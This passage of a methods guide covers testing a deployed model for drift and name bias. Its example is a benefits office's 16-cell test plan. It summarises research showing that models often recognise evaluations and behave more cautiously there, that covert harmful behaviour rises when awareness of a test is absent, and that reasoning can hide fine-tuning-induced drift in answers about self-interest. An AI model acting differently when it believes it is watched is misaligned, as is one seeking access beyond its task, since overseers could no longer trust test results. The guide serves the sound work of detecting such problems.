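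Stella Laurenzo gathered some of this evidence systematically, by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). InfoQ (2026) reports that she found Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that it reasoned less deeply. Her findings match much of what Anthropic later disclosed, although Anthropic didn't confirm all her claims. Session files record what happened in the product, but the tasks in them also change from week to week, so Laurenzo's data are better evidence that something was wrong than of how much the software had changed.

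Complaints also rise for other reasons, and Anthropic says the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team spent a week investigating reports that its coding assistant had got worse. The team found no single large cause, but it removed some older hardware that did slightly worse in evaluations. A separate bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if sessions were independent, a tester would need about 1,200 of them to have a 95% chance of including an affected one at that rate.

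The team also found that more sessions were using compaction, in which the model replaces a long conversation with its own summary, and that performance fell with each compaction. Part of the decline may therefore have come from people using Codex for longer conversations. A fixed set of test sessions would help separate this effect from drift, because their length stays the same when users' habits change.

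A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works. GPT-4o's early users liked the faulty version, and applicants whom a benefits tool wrongly rejects don't know what it would have told somebody with a different name. Complaints are most useful for finding faults that a user can recognise from a single reply, such as a Thai word in an English letter. The office could give its staff a button that saves the full request, the reply, the time and the model name. It could then rerun the reported claims alongside a random sample of others. Codex's improved feedback command did something similar, and let engineers trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it.

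Status pages are a weaker signal because their wording is vague. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced a possible problem with three API services on 27 October 2026. A similar notice about the same model in Codex, copied in Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026), had appeared two weeks earlier. In both cases, OpenAI's first updates named no cause and didn't make clear whether answers had become worse or only slower. In Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice from 27 November, "degraded performance" meant that requests were failing. A tester should record such notices next to the test results and run extra tests when one appears, but shouldn't count a notice as evidence that the answers changed.

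## Confounds that affect every design, and a worked test plan

Some false results come from the test's own software, which sends the requests, collects the replies, extracts a decision from each and discards replies it can't use. A fault at any of these steps can look like a change in the model, or hide a real one.

### Stored replies

To save time and money, some client programs and gateways store each reply and return it when the same request is sent again. The benefits office might think it has asked about a claim five times when it has asked once and received four copies of the answer. The model then appears never to disagree with itself, and because each copy counts as new evidence, a chance difference between two names can look well supported. If the replies are stored long enough, requests sent in September return answers from March, and the test shows no drift even if the model has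 changed.

A model can give matching decisions without a cache. If it approves a claim 70% of the time, five decisions will all match in 17% of cases (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). But if five long explanations match word for word at a temperature of 1, they almost certainly come from a cache. Repeated reply identifiers and implausibly fast responses are further signs of one. The office should switch the cache off. Adding a random string to each prompt would also bypass it, but Zhang and colleagues found that as few as ten nonsense tokens can change answers.

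Prompt caching, which many providers offer, is much less of a worry because the model still writes a new reply each time. The provider stores only its calculations for the opening part of a prompt, such as a long system prompt.

### A scorer that changes

When replies are free text, the office may use a second language model to read each one and record the decision. Suppose one reply in ten says something like "probably eligible, once she sends proof of rent". If the March scorer records this as "eligible" and an updated scorer records it as "refer to a caseworker", the approval rate falls by ten percentage points even though the assistant hasn't changed.

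In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show how much results can depend on the scorer. They sent harmful requests to 35 open models, with and without an extra remark, and scored the replies once with a keyword search and once with a language model. The table gives the average percentage of requests the models complied with.

| Remark added to the request | Language model as scorer | Keyword search |
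|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 17.9 |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2 | 17.4 |
| The situation is real | 12.2 | 17.3 |

Across four kinds of remark, 21 of 140 effects were significant when the language model scored the responses, but only one was significant when the keyword search did. The keyword search probably missed refusals that used unexpected words. If the team had used one scorer for the plain requests and the other for those with remarks, it would have measured the difference between scorers.

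The office can avoid this by keeping every reply and scoring both rounds on the same day with the same scorer, preferably an open model it can store. Rescoring a hundred replies that staff have labelled by hand at each date would show whether the scorer has changed. Kaplan had one scorer label 600 replies twice and got the same label 98.5% of the time, so a few labels differ even when nothing changes.

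A scorer's consistent mistakes largely cancel out when it scores both rounds, as Kaplan argues, but only if the replies keep the same style. A scorer that misreads hedged answers will create a false difference between rounds if the model starts to hedge more often.

### Missing answers

Strict answer matching can mark good replies wrong, as earlier experiments showed, and this biases a comparison when it happens more often in one condition than in the other. The chat app tends to explain its answers, while the API may return only a verdict. If the matching software can't handle explanations, the office will mistake matching errors for a difference between channels.

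Wang and colleagues searched each reply for set patterns and passed any reply where this found no answer to a language model. Together, the two steps found an answer in 99.9% of replies. For most tests, they then checked by hand the replies that the software had marked wrong or unreadable. That check finds right answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers that the software accepted. Hand-checking a random sample of replies from each condition would find both kinds of error.

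Dropping refusals causes a subtler error. Suppose the office sends 100 requests under each name. The model answers "eligible" 60 times and "not eligible" 40 times for Sarah Miller. It answers "eligible" 60 times and "not eligible" 25 times for Fatima Hussain, and refuses to decide the other 15 times. If the tester drops the refusals, Hussain's approval rate is 60 out of 85, or 71%, compared with Miller's 60%. The model then seems to favour Hussain by 11 points, although it approved both women equally often and refused to decide only on Hussain's requests.

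The office should therefore count refusals as a separate outcome and report how often they occur under each condition. It can also calculate the lowest and highest approval rates the missing decisions allow. Fatima Hussain's rate would be 60% if all 15 missing decisions had been rejections and 75% if all had been approvals. Asking again until the model answers doesn't solve the problem, because the eventual answers may differ from the missing ones.

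### Reasoning that varies unseen

Many models now decide how long to reason about a request, and the user may see only the final answer. Two runs at the same setting can therefore differ in how much the model reasons. Huang found that asking models to reason changed their biases towards particular words, positions and verdicts but didn't remove them. A tester who doesn't record the reasoning may thus be unable to explain a change in the answers.

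Whether to correct for the amount of reasoning depends on why it varied. If the provider's software changed between March and September, the office wants to know so that it can ask for more effort. But if the model reasons less about claims from Fatima Hussain and rejects more of them as a result, the shorter reasoning is part of the name's effect, and comparing only replies with equally long reasoning would hide the harm. The office should therefore record the number of reasoning tokens as a separate result and send some of its test requests with reasoning switched off.

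### How reasoning hid a known drift

Kaplan's preprint, dated 18 October 2026, gives the best reason for testing with reasoning off. It treats a drift test like a laboratory scale. A technician checks the scale against itself and against known weights, and labels it with the smallest difference it can measure.

Comparing each version of a model with itself is a null test. Each version answered every question twice, and on questions about self-interest the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. There were 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, such as whether the model would turn down extra access that its task doesn't need.

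For the known weights, Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. In one version all the answers were correct, and in the others a set share was subtly harmful. The amount of training stayed the same, so any difference from the all-correct version should come from the harmful content. Earlier work had found that training on subtly harmful answers can make a model behave worse on unrelated subjects.

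The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drift of about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Smaller drifts are detectable for Qwen with reasoning on because it gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for random variation. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better scorer would hardly help, since the current scorer accounted for at most 16% of the noise.

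The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
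| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At a harmful share of 75%, Qwen with reasoning on would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse. Readings of its internal state before any reasoning had also moved most of the way.

Very little reasoning was enough to hide the change. After 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, the 75% model's drift fell from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning restores the influence of its original safety training. Part of the effect is a ceiling, because reasoning pushes every version towards 100%, but a ceiling can't account for 30 points.

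Discarded replies may have made the hiding look more complete than it was. When Qwen used up its token limit without answering, Kaplan's software discarded the attempt and asked again. This happened at least once on 30% of questions for the model trained on correct advice, and on 40% for the one trained only on harmful advice. In a later run that cut the reasoning short and kept the answer, the 75% model drifted by about 4 points even with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

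A single overall score would also have hidden the damage. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the score for answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points.

This is one preprint by one author, on two small models, and most of the harmful shares rest on a single training run. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, so the study doesn't show that a provider's updates produce the same pattern, or that the drift would also be hidden in large models. But following its advice to test with reasoning on and off takes little effort, and is directly useful to a benefits office that might one day turn reasoning down to save money.

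### Does it matter if the model recognises a test?

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were tests. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark measures only this ability, and a model can recognise a test and still answer as usual.

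Several findings suggest that it often does. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed evaluation awareness in the model QwQ-32B, which then refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of written remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports such remarks in under 5% of replies in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and removing those replies barely changed the main result. In Kaplan's study, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no more than answers to the others.

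These checks depend partly on what models write, which is a poor guide to evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness, although the models' internal states distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Across individual prompts, the internal signal was only weakly related to the written remarks. Filtering out replies that mention a test may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

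Telling a model that it is being tested has clearer effects. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, reports that adding the sentence "This prompt is part of a model evaluation" and a few more words greatly reduced the bias. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described similar results from experiments that added or removed awareness of being tested, with covert harmful behaviour rising when that awareness was absent. Feng and colleagues caution that interventions inside a model may alter refusal directly, so some of the change may not come from recognising a test.

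The experiment by Nayan and colleagues shows why the effect of an added sentence is also hard to interpret. Mentioning a grader lowered compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points, but saying that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Noise can't explain either figure, because identical harmless prompts gave nearly identical rates. The models may simply have become more careful when a remark raised the stakes.

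The purpose a model infers for a test may also affect its answers. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. Similarly, a model might be unusually even-handed with a pair of benefit claims if it interprets them as a fairness test rather than a reading exercise.

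The evidence gives good reason to doubt a finding of no bias from a test that is obviously about fairness, but it doesn't support discarding every result from a recognisable test. If a model that recognises the test becomes equally careful with both names, the gap between them can disappear in the test but remain in daily use. The best control is a plausible task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. The office should use claims like those it receives, under its real system prompt, and should never show the model two identical claims side by side.

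It can also rerun a few claims twice, once with an added sentence saying that they are a test and once with a sentence saying that they are real. If only the test sentence changes the decisions, the model probably wasn't treating the original claims as a test. If neither sentence changes them, awareness of being tested may not affect the decisions, or the model may have behaved as if it were being tested in every version.

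A provider could also recognise a monitor's regular requests and serve them with more care than ordinary traffic.

### A plan with 16 cells

The benefits office can test all four conditions together by using two dates (March and September), two names, two orders of the answer options and two channels (the chat app and the API). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. Sending each of 50 claims five times in every cell takes 16 × 50 × 5 = 4,000 requests.

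The claims should be borderline. Each claim has its own pair of names throughout, one from a list like "Sarah Miller" and one from a list like "Fatima Hussain", so that the result doesn't depend on any single name. The options are "eligible", "not eligible" and "refer to a caseworker", listed without letter labels in that order or in reverse.

On each of five days in March, the office sends every claim once in each of the eight combinations of name, order and channel. That is 400 requests a day, 200 of them through the app. At the pace Wang and colleagues set for themselves, the app requests take about four hours a day. The office repeats the whole test in September.

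### Still only 50 questions

The 80 requests for each claim share the same facts, so the 4,000 replies provide only 50 independent pieces of evidence about claims in general.

The simplest correct analysis turns each claim into one number. For the effect of the name on claim *i*, this is

dᵢ = approval rate over 40 requests with the first name − approval rate over 40 with the second.

The estimated effect is the average of the 50 numbers, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √50. For a permutation test, the office randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each number, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the original one.

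Suppose the name's true effect varies across claims with a standard deviation of 15 points, and randomness in the replies contributes a standard deviation of 9. The combined standard deviation is √(15² + 9²) = 17.5 points, so with 50 claims the standard error is 17.5 / √50, or about 2.5. Increasing the repeats to 50 per cell would take 40,000 requests and reduce the standard error only to 2.2. Using 100 claims with the original five repeats would take 8,000 requests and reduce it to 1.7.

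The plan can reliably detect an average name effect of about 7 points, based on Kaplan's rule that the smallest reliably detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. If the office cares about effects as small as 3.5 points, it needs about 200 claims.

### What the office can and can't interleave

Within each day, the office should send the eight versions of a claim close together, in random order, before moving on to the next claim. Then, if the service slows down at noon or a faulty server joins the pool, the problem should affect both names, both orders and both channels about equally. If a clerk instead ran all the Sarah Miller claims in the morning and all the Fatima Hussain claims after lunch, a difference between the names could be due to the time of day.

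A comparison between March and September can't run both conditions at the same time, so anything else that changed in between, from the app's system prompt to the office's own software, changes along with the date. Even renting a different server can matter, since Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Unlike the name, order and channel comparisons, the date comparison is not an experiment and shows only that something differed between two weeks.

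Spreading the repeats over five days shows how much the results vary within a week. The office can also run a small open model on its own computer in both months, with the same claims and scoring software. If that model also seems to drift, the problem is probably in the office's test, because the model's weights haven't changed.

### Reading main effects and interactions

The table shows invented approval rates, in per cent, with no random variation. "First" and "last" give the position of "eligible" in the list, and each name represents all the names on its own list.

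| Date and channel | Sarah, first | Sarah, last | Fatima, first | Fatima, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, API | 64 | 56 | 64 | 56 |
| March, app | 64 | 56 | 64 | 56 |
| September, API | 64 | 56 | 64 | 56 |
| September, app | 64 | 56 | 52 | 44 |

A factor's main effect is the average of the eight cells with one of its values minus the average of the eight cells with the other. The main effect of order is 62.5 − 54.5 = 8 points, and the difference is also 8 points in every row of the table under both names. The main effects of name, date and channel are each 60 − 57 = 3 points.

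Those three small effects all come from a single large one. In September, the app approves applicants with names like Fatima Hussain 12 percentage points less often than the others. No other combination of date and channel shows a gap, so averaging over all of them reduces the 12 points to 3, a gap that doesn't occur in any of them.

An interaction measures whether one factor's effect depends on another. For name and date it is

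gap between names in September − gap between names in March = 6 − 0 = 6 points,

where the 6 averages the app's 12 and the API's zero. Adding the channel gives a three-way interaction. The gap grew by 12 points in the app and by nothing through the API, so this interaction is 12 − 0 = 12 points, which leads the office to look for a change in the app.

Interactions are harder to measure because each gap is calculated from fewer replies. Calculated this way, a two-way interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, and a three-way interaction has four times. With the figures assumed above, the 12-point interaction would have a standard error of at least 5 points, so the office would detect it at most about two times in three.

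It is easier to measure the gap between names separately for each date and channel. For the September app, the standard error would be about 3.3 points, and the test would detect a 12-point gap more than 80% of the time, even after correcting for four such comparisons. The office would then know that the app treats the two groups differently in September, though it might be less sure that the problem is new.

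A ceiling effect can also produce an interaction. If the app approved 98% of all claims, no name could raise the approval rate there by more than 2 percentage points, so the gap between names would look smaller than through the API even if the model were just as biased.

### What to record and what to decide first

For each request, the office should save the full text it sent, the settings, the time, the account, the channel and the unedited reply. Where the channel shows them, it should also save the model name and version returned with the reply, the reply's identifier, the reason the reply ended and the number of reasoning tokens. It should record failed attempts and retries in the same file, and put the decision in a separate column with the scorer's version so that it can rescore the replies later. The app shows less than the API, but a clerk can note the app's version and the model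 name on the screen.

Two rehearsals can show whether the analysis works. For a null test, the office compares the first and third days in March with the second and fourth, which should differ no more than expected by chance. For a known dose, it lowers the savings limit in a copy of the rules so that five of the 50 claims no longer qualify, then runs the test again. If the model applies the new limit but the analysis doesn't show a fall on those five claims, the test has a fault that the office should fix before relying on it.

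The office needs to write down its remaining choices before it sends the first real request. The design has 15 main effects and interactions, so at least one false alarm is likely. The office therefore names its main comparisons, such as the four gaps between names, and treats the rest as leads. It also sets the largest gap it would tolerate, how refusals and unreadable replies count, how many retries it allows, which reasoning settings it will test and when it will stop collecting data. If it has to change the plan later, it should report the original analysis next to the new one.
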